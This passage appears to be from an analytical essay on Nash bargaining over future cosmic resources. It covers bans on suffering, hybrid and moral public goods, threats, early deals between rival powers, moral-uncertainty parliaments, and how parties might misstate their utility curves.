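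All this assumes that the ban holds, and a ban is harder to enforce than a division of territory. Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Representatives from the furthest galaxies would need 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take another 55 million to get back. The congress could send inspectors, but rule-breakers might destroy them. He suggests mixing the factions within each galaxy so they can keep each other in check, or agreeing on one compromise before any ships leave and sending it everywhere. The second option needs digital minds that keep their goals for billions of years, and he doubts anyone could reliably build them.

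A modest party that didn't trust the ban could keep its spare galaxies and leave them empty. This would prevent suffering there, but the resource-hungry party would lose the whole value of each galaxy instead of a fraction *c* of it.

Some people may also refuse to trade on principle. Before the 2024 election, Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans about deals in which political opponents, or opponents on abortion, send their donations to a neutral cause so that the donations don't cancel out. Large majorities seemed open to such deals, but people with stronger views were less willing. The main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs as something to sell. Tomasik notes that offering money for a sacred value tends to make people more resistant, whereas offering another sacred value can work. That is mildly encouraging for bargaining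 over a ban on suffering, since a utilitarian would see the galaxies received in return as room for happy lives and not as a bribe.

### Using the same galaxy for two values

Sometimes one use of a galaxy can satisfy both parties. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls such a use a hybrid good. Two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

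Two parties with linear values and equal power gain from filling the universe with a hybrid, instead of dividing it, only if the hybrid is fairly good by both standards. Suppose a hybrid galaxy gives each party a fraction *h* of the value it would get from using the galaxy in its own way. Dividing the universe equally gives each party half its maximum, while filling it with the hybrid gives each a fraction *h* of its maximum, so *h* has to be more than a half.

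Tomasik's example of a dispute between deep ecologists and animal welfarists narrowly passes this test. If the two sides fought for control with equal chances of winning, each could expect 50 points out of 100. They could instead compromise by removing about 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, starting with insects that the large animals don't need, and adding lifelike robots and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that each side would value this compromise at about 60 points.

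Even a perfect hybrid would only double what two linear parties get. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal on a hundred different views at once, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

Forethought doubts that two linear views would usually come close to doubling. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that a few uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit of resources than almost all others. If each view has a different and very specific best use, a mixture of the two is likely to be poor by both standards. A hybrid that achieves 10 per cent of the maximum on each view gives each a fifth of the value it would get from an equal split.

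The evidence for this is rather indirect. It includes the uneven distribution of wealth and scientific citations, and a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. I wouldn't infer much about uses of galaxies from that survey. But the argument only requires that compromises between two highly specialised uses tend to be much worse than either use, so exact numbers aren't necessary.

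Views that look similar may be especially hard to combine. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods.

Parties with linear values can still gain by trading if they need different materials. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants paperclips and needs planets for their iron and carbon, and another that wants to run happy simulated minds and needs stars for energy. If each gets 90 per cent of its possible value from the material it prefers and 10 per cent from the other, an equal split of everything gives both factions 50 per cent, while giving all the planets to the first and all the stars to the second gives both 90 per cent.

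Hybrids are much easier when one party's wants are capped, because a large amount of something mediocre can satisfy that party. Suppose the capped party wants only 1 per cent of the universe, and considers the resource-hungry party's galaxies a hundredth as good as its own. The resource-hungry party can then take the whole universe and the capped party will be fully satisfied without owning any of it, provided it doesn't object to what else happens there.

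### Goods that everyone values a little

Many parties with linear values can sometimes gain far more from bargaining than two can. In its 2026 essay on moral public goods, Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with "consensium", a good that everyone values, such as a civilisation of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

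Acting alone, each person builds simulations. But if they all agree to make consensium instead, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of consensium, each a thousandth as valuable to them. By each person's own standards, the result is a thousand times better. Forethought calls consensium a moral public good because people value its existence for moral reasons and benefit whether or not they contributed to it.

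If *n* people each value their private good *r* times as much as the shared one, each gains by a factor of *n*/*r*, so the deal benefits them only if *n* is larger than *r*. People may therefore prefer a smaller coalition with values closer to their own. Someone who values their nation's benefit a hundred times as much as consensium would rather join a billion fellow nationalists than 10 billion people of every kind.

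Forethought also tests the idea in its model of people with square root utility for basic goods and linear utility for simulations of themselves. In the model, 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each values simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium. Without coordination, they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on consensium. With coordination, they spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on consensium, so the money for consensium, the shared good, comes from people's easily satisfied wants as well as their insatiable ones. Each person cuts their spending on basics from $400 to $100 because when everyone gives up a dollar, consensium gets $10 billion.

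Each person would do even better if everyone else contributed and they did not. Nash's model rules out such free-riding because the deal fails if any party refuses. A real contract could likewise take effect only if everyone signs, but then one stubborn or confused person in a million could block it. If only 90 per cent of people had to sign, each would have an incentive to hold out and hope that others reach the threshold. Forethought also considers that people might alter their own minds to stop caring about consensium, so that nobody asks them to contribute. It tentatively prefers governments that can tax, although they could also tax people who don't value consensium at all.

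Another possibility is evidential cooperation in large worlds, which involves agents too far apart ever to communicate. If many of them reason alike, one agent's decision to fund a shared good is evidence that the others are funding it too. An agent that bases its choices on such evidence has no reason to free-ride, because its refusal would be evidence that the others are refusing. This could give even a dictator a reason to fund shared goods, but only if the dictator accepts this contested approach to decisions and thinks the agents' choices are correlated strongly enough.

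Satiable private wants weaken the case for coordination. If people want only a fixed amount for themselves and place any value on consensium, they will spend the rest on consensium without a deal. A dictator might then fund more of it than a large population would, because the dictator has only one person's private wants to satisfy first. Coordination also makes no difference if people always spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, as many seem to do today. What people agree to fund can also be harmful. Forethought mentions that people might join together to punish wrongdoers excessively.

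### Threats

A party that cares about what others do has something to bargain for, but its concern also gives others a way to hurt it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Even if Bob gives in and Alice leaves the animals alone, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. Alice could also threaten to withhold something Bob values, but Forethought thinks threatening to cause harm generally gives her more leverage for the same resources.

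In Nash's theory, a credible threat lowers the victim's utility at the disagreement point. Return to the case where the ban costs the resource-hungry party a third and the modest party gets all of it. Suppose the resource-hungry party now commits to causing suffering if the talks fail, enough to put the modest party as far below zero as full satisfaction is above it. The modest party's gain from a deal rises from (1 + *b*)/2 to (3 + *b*)/2, so the product is proportional to

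(3 + *b*)(1 − *b*/3) = 3 − *b*²/3.

This is largest when *b* is zero, so the threat removes the entire ban. The modest party still gets its 1 per cent, because its opponent gives up so little by allowing it. The threat would have to be about 50 times as bad for the modest party to lose its galaxies too.

A linear party's share would fall from a half to nothing if its fallback were as far below zero as owning the universe is above it. But if the party weighs good and bad equally, a threat that large would require a whole universe of misery. A much smaller threat could be enough against a party with satiable values. If the capped party thinks that misery in a hundredth of the universe would be as bad as its best outcome is good, the resource-hungry party could get out of the ban by threatening to create misery in only that hundredth.

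Satiable values are especially vulnerable when someone carries out a threat. For a classical utilitarian, devoting 1 per cent of all resources to the worst possible uses lowers the value of the future by only two percentage points. If bad things count a hundred times as much as good ones, the same 1 per cent makes the whole future worse than nothing. A party that wants only a utopia in the Milky Way, and counts good and bad separately with no limit on the bad, is vulnerable even if it weights them equally. One galaxy of comparable misery cancels its utopia, and a second makes the future worse than nothing.

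Such a party could avoid the problem by limiting how bad it considers any outcome to be. But then, once the universe was bad enough, the party would hardly mind if somebody added vast amounts of further suffering, which Forethought finds implausible. Alternatively, it could subtract the bad from the good before applying any limit, so that happy galaxies made up for miserable ones. This would also be odd, because if a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled a million galaxies of misery, adding one utopia around a single star could turn a worthless future into a nearly ideal one.

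Forethought expects that if people can prevent threats of this kind, trade could lead to a future that is mostly great on nearly every view except the linear ones. If even a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats, the future would no longer be mostly great on most of the bounded views either. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but says it hasn't studied them in depth. Little public research on them exists, partly because spreading knowledge about threats might encourage people to make them.

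The law already forbids some threats, such as blackmail, but it is hard to write a rule that would stop extortion without also stopping legitimate deals. For example, a faction that accepts payment for a ban on suffering gives up something real if it would have used painful algorithms anyway. Another faction might start using them only because it knows that somebody will pay it to stop, and an outsider may have no way to tell the two apart.

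## Agreeing before the outcome is known

In the cases so far, the parties have mostly known what they would get without a deal. Parties with rival values are more likely to face a contest that either could win, so each has to compare the deal with a gamble. Modest parties would give up a lot to avoid that gamble.

### When the alternative is a contest

In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything within reach. Tomasik argues that both sides should prefer a compromise if their returns to control diminish. He expects the terms to depend on each side's chance of winning. He admits that this means "might makes right", but sees no way to avoid it.

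A linear party with a 50 per cent chance of winning everything won't accept less than half, so its opponent can't get more than half. A modest opponent will usually settle for much less than half. In the table, each modest party bargains with a linear party, and if they fail to agree, they toss a coin for the whole universe. The toss would leave every party 50 per cent satisfied on average.

| Curve | Sure share as good as the toss | Nash share | Satisfaction with the Nash share | Linear opponent's share |
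|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Square root | 25% | 36.9% | 61% | 63.1% |
| Logarithmic | 0.1% | 9.1% | 83% | 90.9% |
| Smoothly saturating | 0.7% | 4.5% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Capped | 0.5% | 1% | 100% | 99% |

Two parties with linear values gain nothing by agreeing to split the universe, because each values a guaranteed half as much as a coin toss for all of it. If one party's values are capped, an agreement doubles its expected satisfaction and nearly doubles its opponent's. Capped parties gain the most from the deal, although they keep the smallest share of the universe.

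Forethought compares such deals to insurance. Like a homeowner paying a premium, the party with logarithmic utility gives up 41 of the 50 percentage points it would win on average to guarantee the other 9. The parties must agree before they know the outcome, just as a homeowner must buy insurance before the damage occurs.

### Two powers and 10,000 units

In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly everything. The winner would have 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both powers have logarithmic utility, each values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so an agreement to take 5,000 each is far better for both. Any division that gives each power more than 100 units would also benefit both, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to bargain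 over.

Logarithmic powers can reach a deal even if they disagree about who would win. Each prefers an even split as long as it puts its own chance of winning below about 92 per cent, so both could be 90 per cent confident of winning and still agree to it. Two linear powers that were each 60 per cent confident could not agree on any split, because each would want at least 60 per cent of the resources. Tomasik suggests that such disagreements may be one reason why people and animals fight when they could divide the prize.

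Since the two powers are identical, the Nash solution also gives each of them 5,000 units. Forethought's essay doesn't consider the case where only one power has logarithmic utility, so the following calculation extends its example.

Suppose the other power is linear. The race is worth 5,000.5 units to it on average, so it would refuse an even split by half a unit. If the logarithmic power gets *x* units, the product of gains is

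(log₁₀ *x* − 2) × (4,999.5 − *x*),

where 2 is the logarithm of the 100 units that the race is worth to it. The product is largest when

ln(*x*/100) = (4,999.5 − *x*)/*x*.

Both sides are about 2.62 when *x* is 1,380. The logarithmic power therefore gets about 1,380 units and the linear power gets 8,620.

The logarithmic power has conceded 86 per cent of the resources, but it has gained a great deal by its own standards. It values a guaranteed 1,380 units as much as a 78 per cent chance of winning the race, and it previously had only a 50 per cent chance. The linear power values its 8,620 units as much as an 86 per cent chance of winning.

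If each power had securely owned 5,000 units, they would have had no reason to trade and would have kept them. Replacing those holdings with a gamble that has the same average leaves the logarithmic power with about 3,620 fewer units. Roughly two thirds of this loss arises because the gamble is worth only 100 units to it. If the powers divided the surplus evenly, it would get those 100 units plus half of the remaining 4,900, or 2,550 in total. It loses the other third because it fears losing the surplus more than its opponent does, and so bargains less hard.

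Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, separate these two effects more generally for a family of utility curves. When a party becomes more risk-averse, its bargaining position weakens and the size of the surplus changes. They show that if the agreement contains no gamble, a party's greater risk aversion always benefits its opponent, even when the fallback is risky.

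The earlier proof needs only a small change to cover this case. Let *g* be the party's average utility from the fallback gamble. Its fear of ruin is now (*u*(*x*) − *g*)/*u*′(*x*), since failed talks would cost it only what the deal adds to the gamble. Suppose a concave function *k* makes the party more risk-averse. The new average utility from the gamble is at most *k*(*g*), and

*k*(*u*(*x*)) − *k*(*g*) ≥ *k*′(*u*(*x*)) × (*u*(*x*) − *g*).

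Dividing by the new slope, *k*′(*u*(*x*)) × *u*′(*x*), shows that the party's fear of ruin is at least as high as before, so the party gets the same share or less.

This argument fails if the agreement is also a gamble, as in the earlier example of the expedition. Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, studied bargains where both the agreement and the fallback are risky. As Li and colleagues report, one party's greater risk aversion may not help its opponent in such bargains. The more risk-averse party values both gambles less, so the surplus can grow or shrink. The opponent is more likely to lose if the agreement is very risky, the party's fallback is fairly safe, and the party is much less risk-averse than the opponent. Such a party bears most of the risk in the agreement, so the agreement loses much of its value to that party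 when it becomes more cautious.

In Li and colleagues' model of ordinary insurance, a client's greater risk aversion always favours the insurer. If the insurer is risk-neutral, the policy leaves the client with the same wealth whether or not the loss occurs. A more risk-averse client accepts a lower guaranteed wealth, and so pays a higher premium and receives a smaller net payout.

The outcome of the two-power case also depends heavily on how bad losing would be. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, with 10,000 still available to divide, the logarithmic power would get about 2,550 units instead of 1,380. Guaranteeing the loser 1 per cent of the resources nearly doubles the logarithmic power's share, which fits Rausser and Simon's conclusion that a bargainer's attitude to bad outcomes matters most.

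### Insuring against a small universe

People who agree in advance how to divide distant galaxies may not know how many there are. Baqaee and Watt (2010), in *Sharing a Risky Cake*, studied Nash bargaining over a cake whose size the parties learn only after they agree. If one party is risk-neutral and the other is risk-averse, the risk-averse party gets a fixed amount whatever the size of the cake. The more risk-averse it is, the smaller that amount. The amount need not be fixed if the parties have different beliefs about the size, because a risk-averse party that is more optimistic may accept a risk it would otherwise refuse.

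Guaranteeing a fixed amount may be impossible if the total turns out too small to cover it. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie's utility is linear in resources and Bob's is logarithmic. They will inherit equal halves of either 200 units or 20, with even odds. Bob's share averages 55 units, but he values it only as much as a guaranteed 31.6. Forethought suggests that Bob could give Annie 30 units if the total is large and receive 8 from her if it is small. This would raise the value of Bob's share to about 35.5 guaranteed units and Annie's average from 55 to 66.

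The Nash solution goes slightly further. Bob gets all 20 units if the total is small and about 68 of the 200 if it is large. If Annie had enough resources elsewhere, she would guarantee Bob about 42 units in either case.

People with the same attitude to risk can make similar deals if they care about different possibilities. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave the example of Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares much more about the near future. They think the universe is equally likely to be vast, able to support an almost unimaginably large amount of computation, or small, able to support only about 10¹²⁰ operations. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and that she will give him $100,000 if it is vast.

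Tom risks ten times as much as he stands to receive, but a dollar is worth far more than ten times as much to him if the universe is vast, because it might then help to secure far more happy lives. Eve gains $450,000 on average. The deal works even if neither of them is risk-averse.

Tom can still gain only a limited amount from such trades. Forethought points out that even in a large market at fair odds, someone who moves all their resources into a possibility with probability *q* can multiply their expected impact by at most 1/*q*. For Tom, *q* is a half, so he could at most double his expected impact, even if he valued a dollar a trillion times as much in the vast universe.

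### Trading with yourself

Dai was mainly interested in what happens when one person is torn between Tom's values and Eve's. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed that someone unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates then bargain over what the person should do.

Suppose half the delegates are Toms and half are Eves, and they bargain before anyone knows whether the universe is small or vast. Without a deal, each side would keep half the votes in either case. The Toms hardly care what happens in the small universe, so they lose almost nothing by trading away all their votes there. If the Eves value votes equally in both universes, the Nash solution gives the Toms three quarters of the votes in the vast universe and none in the small one. The Eves get the rest.

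Cosmologists now think the amount of computation our universe can support is finite, and Dai put the limit at roughly 10¹²⁰ operations. If the bargain is binding, the person should now ignore the Toms entirely. But 10¹²⁰ operations could support an enormous number of happy lives. Because of a bargain nobody made, a person who gives total utilitarianism a 50% chance of being true would have to treat those lives as unimportant.

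One reason to honour the bargain is that, under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Dai found the result counterintuitive and became more sceptical of the parliament. But he also saw a drawback to forbidding trades. Without them, a person can choose an option that is no better than some alternative under any of their moral theories and worse under at least one.

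One reader replied that the person might be unable to keep the bargain. If the universe had turned out to be vast, the person would have owed Tom's side much more effort, but people who sacrifice too much of their comfort often work less effectively for years. The Eves would then have no claim to the votes they were promised in return. This is a good objection to some versions of the deal, though it seems weaker if the parliament trades only money.

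The same reader doubted that the deal was needed. A philanthropist who divides money equally between helping people now and protecting the distant future will probably give more to the future after learning that the universe is vast, and less after learning that it is small. This explains a shift towards present concerns without an imaginary deal, but it doesn't explain why the utilitarian delegates should lose every vote.

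A different reply concerned how often the parliament should meet. If it decides one action at a time, its delegates can't trade present choices for future ones, even when all of them would support the trade. If it decides every future choice at once, they can make those trades, but the parliament is much harder to use and needs some way to respond when the person learns more about ethics. The reader suggested that delegates could bargain over plans covering every way the person's moral views might change, but called this even messier.

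Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, develop a formal version of bargaining within one person. They use a Nash product in which each theory's gain is raised to the power of its credence, the probability the person assigns to it. This avoids the earlier problem of deciding who counts as a separate party, because splitting a theory with 60 per cent credence into two identical copies with 30 per cent each doesn't change the result.

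The disagreement point is harder to specify, because moral theories don't really negotiate and nothing in the world determines what would happen if they failed to agree. One option is the worst available result for each theory. Another is a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding alone equals the credence assigned to it, but this would make the fallback a gamble again.

How much the bargain covers also matters. In one of their examples, Jenny thinks total utilitarianism and a common-sense moral view are equally likely to be right. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. Where the money goes matters most under utilitarianism, while not killing matters most under the common-sense view. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she bargains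 over both together, she lets two people die and gives the money to preventing extinction. On a scale from −10 to 10, this result scores 9 under both theories, while the two coin tosses average 0.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a defect. The most complete bargain would include every choice Jenny might ever face, which is impractical, and any smaller selection seems arbitrary. Dai's puzzle gives a reason to doubt even the complete bargain, because including choices in universes that turned out not to exist removes the utilitarian delegates from our universe.

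Nash's rule is averse to moral risk, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this aversion applies only to each theory's average, so the rule may not protect those delegates. It ranks an option that gives each of two theories 1.5 units above one that gives them 2 and 1, since the products are 2.25 and 2. But suppose somebody is equally unsure whether to fund work against poverty or work for animals, and each theory's value rises in proportion to the money its cause receives. Nash's rule then ranks an even split of the budget exactly as high as a coin toss for all of it. People drawn to splitting their donations would probably be less happy to toss the coin.

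The Toms have the same problem. Their average gain from Dai's trade is large, so the trade satisfies the rule even though it leaves them with nothing in one of the two universes. The rule protects a theory against doing badly on average, but not against doing badly in the universe that turns out to be actual.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer the usual approach, which multiplies the value each theory gives to an option by the credence in that theory, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. They think the best defence of bargaining is that it is less prone to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence controls a decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. On the usual approach, the Toms might dominate the parliament in both universes if the scale used to measure their values made their stakes large enough.

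### Whether to sign early

Real parties can actually agree to a deal, but they have to do so while the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought shows that in its two-power example, waiting reduces the surplus on average. The surplus is 9,800 units when the odds are even, about 6,000 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and under 900 when it has a 99 per cent chance. The odds may later move towards even, but on average such a move raises the surplus by less than an equal move the other way lowers it.

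Delay also hurts both sides when one power has logarithmic utility and the other has linear utility. Suppose each is equally likely to become the favourite, and they wait until one has a 90 per cent chance of winning before agreeing on the Nash solution. The logarithmic power gets about 6,220 units if it is ahead and 188 if it is behind. Before it knows which it will be, this prospect is worth as much to it as a guaranteed payoff of about 1,080 units, compared with the 1,380 it could have had by agreeing at once. The linear power's average falls from 8,620 units to about 6,800.

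Tomasik is more cautious about early compromise. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a lot, so he wouldn't want it to settle for too little now. He compares it with a start-up deciding whether to sell, but his example, Groupon, also shows the danger of waiting. It turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. In principle, the odds used in an early deal can reflect the chance of future growth, but only if the other side also believes in that growth.

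Forethought also sees benefits for people outside the deal. If two powers share resources, people may be able to compare the two systems and move from one to the other, and the powers can trade later. A single winner might impose narrow values that people couldn't escape.

A deal is worth little if the side that gains the lead can break it. Forethought suggests that the powers could grow in step, so that neither gains a decisive lead, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not. Agreements that last for less time might be easier to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years. But a power that has become stronger by the time of the review can demand better terms, so the agreement provides much less insurance against falling behind.

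Courts can enforce private deals, but under most common-law systems, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, such as a future government grant of rights to stars. If the government auctioned these rights instead, people could make the same bets with money they already own, which a third party would hold until the outcome was known.

Forethought's main worry is that people would sign before they were wise enough to judge the terms. Losing a fair bet doesn't show that it was a mistake, though the loser may regret it. Regret is more serious when it comes from realising that the reasoning was poor from the start. Suppose the logarithmic power accepts 1,380 units instead of a gamble worth 5,000 on average, and later decides, after more thought, that every unit matters equally. By its new standards, it accepted little more than a quarter of what the gamble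 was worth. This risk is greatest for modest parties, since they concede the most and reflection may make their values more linear.

People who don't understand what they own are also easy to exploit. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Many people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought notes that such mistakes would be even harder to recover from if people could no longer earn much by working.

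Forethought suggests safeguards such as testing whether people understand a deal before they sign, or letting a future AI model that the parties agree on cancel deals that were badly judged at the time. The model would have to distinguish mistakes from bad luck, since every loser would have a reason to claim a mistake. Another proposal is to limit how much anyone can stake, for example to 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. Forethought favours gradually allowing the most promising deals. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between states, though it thinks those deals would be the hardest to arrange.

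A 10 per cent cap would preserve much of the benefit for cautious parties. Suppose both powers in Forethought's example have logarithmic utility and each promises the other a tenth of whatever it ends up with. The winner then keeps about 9,000 units and the loser gets about 1,000. To each power, that prospect is worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 if there is no deal and 5,000 if they agree to an even split.

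When only one power is logarithmic, the cap mostly hurts the other. Under the Nash solution, the logarithmic power would hand over the full 1,000 units if it won and receive about 166 if it lost. It would value this deal about as much as a guaranteed 1,220 units, not much less than the 1,380 it would get without a cap, and would end up with more than 4,500 units on average. The linear power's average gain from the deal would fall from about 3,620 units to about 420.

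## When a party misstates its values

Nash assumed that each party knows exactly what the other wants. Real parties would have to rely partly on each other's word, and a party with diminishing returns has a reason to lie. Suppose an arbitrator asks both parties for their utility curves and applies Nash's rule to the answers. If one party's utility is the square root of its share and the other's is linear, honest answers give the first party a third of the universe. If it claims to be linear too, it gets half, and its satisfaction, measured by its true curve, rises from 58 to 71 per cent. Its opponent's satisfaction falls from 67 to 50 per cent.

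When a party is easier to satisfy, the same lie helps it less and hurts its opponent more. The smoothly saturating party gains about one percentage point of satisfaction while its opponent loses 45. The capped party gains nothing, because it already had the 1 per cent it wants. The lie gives it another 49 per cent that it can't use and that its opponent could have filled with happy lives. It doesn't need the lie for protection either, because honesty gets it the full 1 per cent from any opponent who claims a concave curve. A slight preference for telling the truth would keep it honest, but a slight doubt about whether 1 per cent is enough would lead it to lie.

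### Why both parties claim to be linear

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed bargaining in which both parties can lie about their values. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, describes their model as the simplest "distortion game". Two risk-averse parties divide a single good, and each may report any concave utility function. Everybody knows that both want more of the good, so a party can lie only about how quickly its gains from having more diminish.

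Claiming to be linear is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other party reports. By the theorem about risk aversion, a party that claims a less concave curve gets at least as large a share against any given opponent, and no concave curve is less concave than a straight line. Both parties therefore claim to be linear and split the good equally.

If getting nothing counts as 0 and getting everything counts as 1, Nash's rule gives each party a claimed utility of at least one half. Gómez traces this property to Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981). To see why it holds, let the claimed utilities at the Nash solution be *v* and *w*. The curve of points with the same product has a tangent there that meets the first party's axis at 2*v*, and the whole feasible set lies on or below this tangent. The feasible set includes the point (1, 0), where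 the first party gets everything, so 2*v* must be at least 1. A party that claims to be linear is therefore guaranteed at least half the good.

When both parties lie, the result changes only if their true utility curves differ. If one of two parties with square root utility claims to have linear utility, it gets two thirds of the resources, but if both do, each gets half, as they would by being honest. Gómez points out that the equilibrium favours the more risk-averse party, because a party whose utility is already close to linear has little room to understate its risk aversion.

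### Claims that bend upward

The equal split depends on limiting both parties to claiming concave utility functions. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, suggests reading this limit as public knowledge that the parties are risk-averse. An arbitrator could also impose it. But Gómez argues that without an arbitrator, a party willing to lie has no reason to stop at a linear utility function and could claim to love risk.

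Gómez therefore lets each party claim any increasing utility curve. If the claims produce a feasible set that isn't convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. No claim is dominant in this game, and it has many equilibria, including every division that both parties truly like at least as much as the coin toss. In his example, which works like a bargain between the square root party and a linear one, the square root party can get anywhere from a quarter to a half of the resources.

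The range is much wider for more risk-averse parties. By the same theorem, the logarithmic party could get anything from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the universe, compared with 8.1 per cent if both sides are honest. A modest party that benefits from lying when claims must be concave could therefore get far less than its honest share if that requirement is dropped.

Gómez finds that the party that commits to a claim first has the advantage. Suppose the linear party irrevocably claims that its utility from a share *y* is *y*^2.41. This claimed utility reaches one half, the value of a coin toss for everything, only when *y* is three quarters, so any agreement under Nash's rule must give the linear party at least a three-quarter share. The square root party can accept the remaining quarter or force a coin toss, which it values equally. If the square root party commits first, it can secure half in the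 same way.

Both parties can also claim too much. If the square root party in effect demands at least half, and the linear party at least three quarters, neither can gain by backing down alone. They toss the coin, although both would prefer the honest division. These results rely on Gómez's assumption that incompatible claims lead to a fair toss. A worse penalty would change what each party could demand.

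### Lying about several goods

If the parties are dividing several goods, they can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel lets each party report any concave, increasing utility function over all the goods, along with a rule for breaking ties. He shows that some equilibrium outcomes match what the parties would buy in a market if they had equal budgets and neither could buy more of a good than exists. With a single good, this means each party gets half.

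For example, one of Tomasik's two factions wants planets for paperclips, and the other wants stars to power happy minds. If all the planets together cost as much as all the stars, each faction can buy all of the material it prefers, and both get 90 per cent of their possible value. In the matching equilibrium, both claim to value the planets and the stars equally, though each values its preferred material nine times as much as the other material. These false claims leave many divisions tied under Nash's rule, and the tie-breaking rule can select the one that both factions want.

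A party's purchases in such a market depend on how it ranks bundles of goods, not on its attitude to gambles. Risk aversion therefore carries no penalty in these equilibria, as with one good. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, finds the same market outcomes among the equilibria of a rule that puts the parties' utilities on a common scale and adds them up, so the result isn't unique to Nash's rule.

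Other equilibria are possible. Kıbrıs notes that lying can lead to outcomes that are worse for everyone than some available alternative. With two parties, limiting reports to linear functions prevents this, because every equilibrium then matches a market outcome. Kıbrıs also allows the parties to begin with different holdings, and the market then starts from those holdings.

Shared goods, such as the consensium that everyone values a little, are harder. Kıbrıs studies equilibria in which each party pays its own price per unit of the shared good, and the prices add up to the cost of producing it. Truthful preferences again determine some of the equilibrium outcomes. But in one of his two-party examples, the equilibrium outcome is inefficient even though both parties report linear functions. The bargaining rule in that example switches abruptly between favouring one party and the other, which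 Nash's rule doesn't do.

### When it pays to look cautious

A modest party that claims to be linear may lose the deal if the alternative is a contest. Suppose the contest is a fair coin toss for the universe, but the linear opponent thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The opponent will refuse anything less than 60 per cent of the universe. The logarithmic party would accept much less than the remaining 40 per cent, but if it claims to be linear and to have an even chance, it has to demand half. If it sticks to that claim, the parties fight, and it gets a gamble that it values only as much as a guaranteed thousandth of the universe.

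In other cases, a party benefits from seeming more risk-averse than it is. In the earlier example of a risky expedition to a distant cluster, a linear party that claimed to have square root utility would get 68 per cent of the cluster instead of 60 if the expedition succeeded. But if it claimed to be much more cautious than that, the expedition would look impossible.

Osborne also found that in his model, where each side can only hold out or give in, a party may want to appear more risk-averse. Opponents tend to give in sooner to risk-averse parties, so a party with linear utility might win sooner if it could pass for one with square root utility.

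### Delegates and changed values

A party that doesn't want to lie could appoint a negotiator who honestly wants more. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, treats delegation as a way for both sides to commit themselves. Each side chooses a negotiator, and the negotiators then bargain. Under Nash's rule, a square root party represented by a linear negotiator would get half the universe when bargaining with a linear opponent, the same share it would get by lying.

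For this to work, the opponent must know what the negotiator wants, and the party must be unable to overrule or replace the negotiator when talks become tense. Whether anyone could meet these conditions in a bargain over galaxies is conjecture. There is also a danger that a negotiator who wants half the universe will keep it.

A capped party may do best with a negotiator who cares less than it does about owning galaxies. In the earlier example, a party gets half its utility from owning 1 per cent of the universe and half from a ban on creating suffering. If the ban halves the value of resources to its opponent, the Nash solution applies the ban to half the universe. If the party instead sends a negotiator who puts nine tenths of the weight on the ban, coverage rises to 94 per cent. The party still gets its 1 per cent, and its satisfaction rises from 75 to 97 per cent, while its opponent's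 falls from 74 to 52 per cent. Falsely claiming to care that much about the ban would have the same effect, so a party can have a reason to lie even when it has all the galaxies it wants.

Gómez's model directly supports committing in advance, but only when the parties can claim to have convex utility. If they can claim only concave utility, committing first gives no advantage, because claiming linear utility is best in any case.

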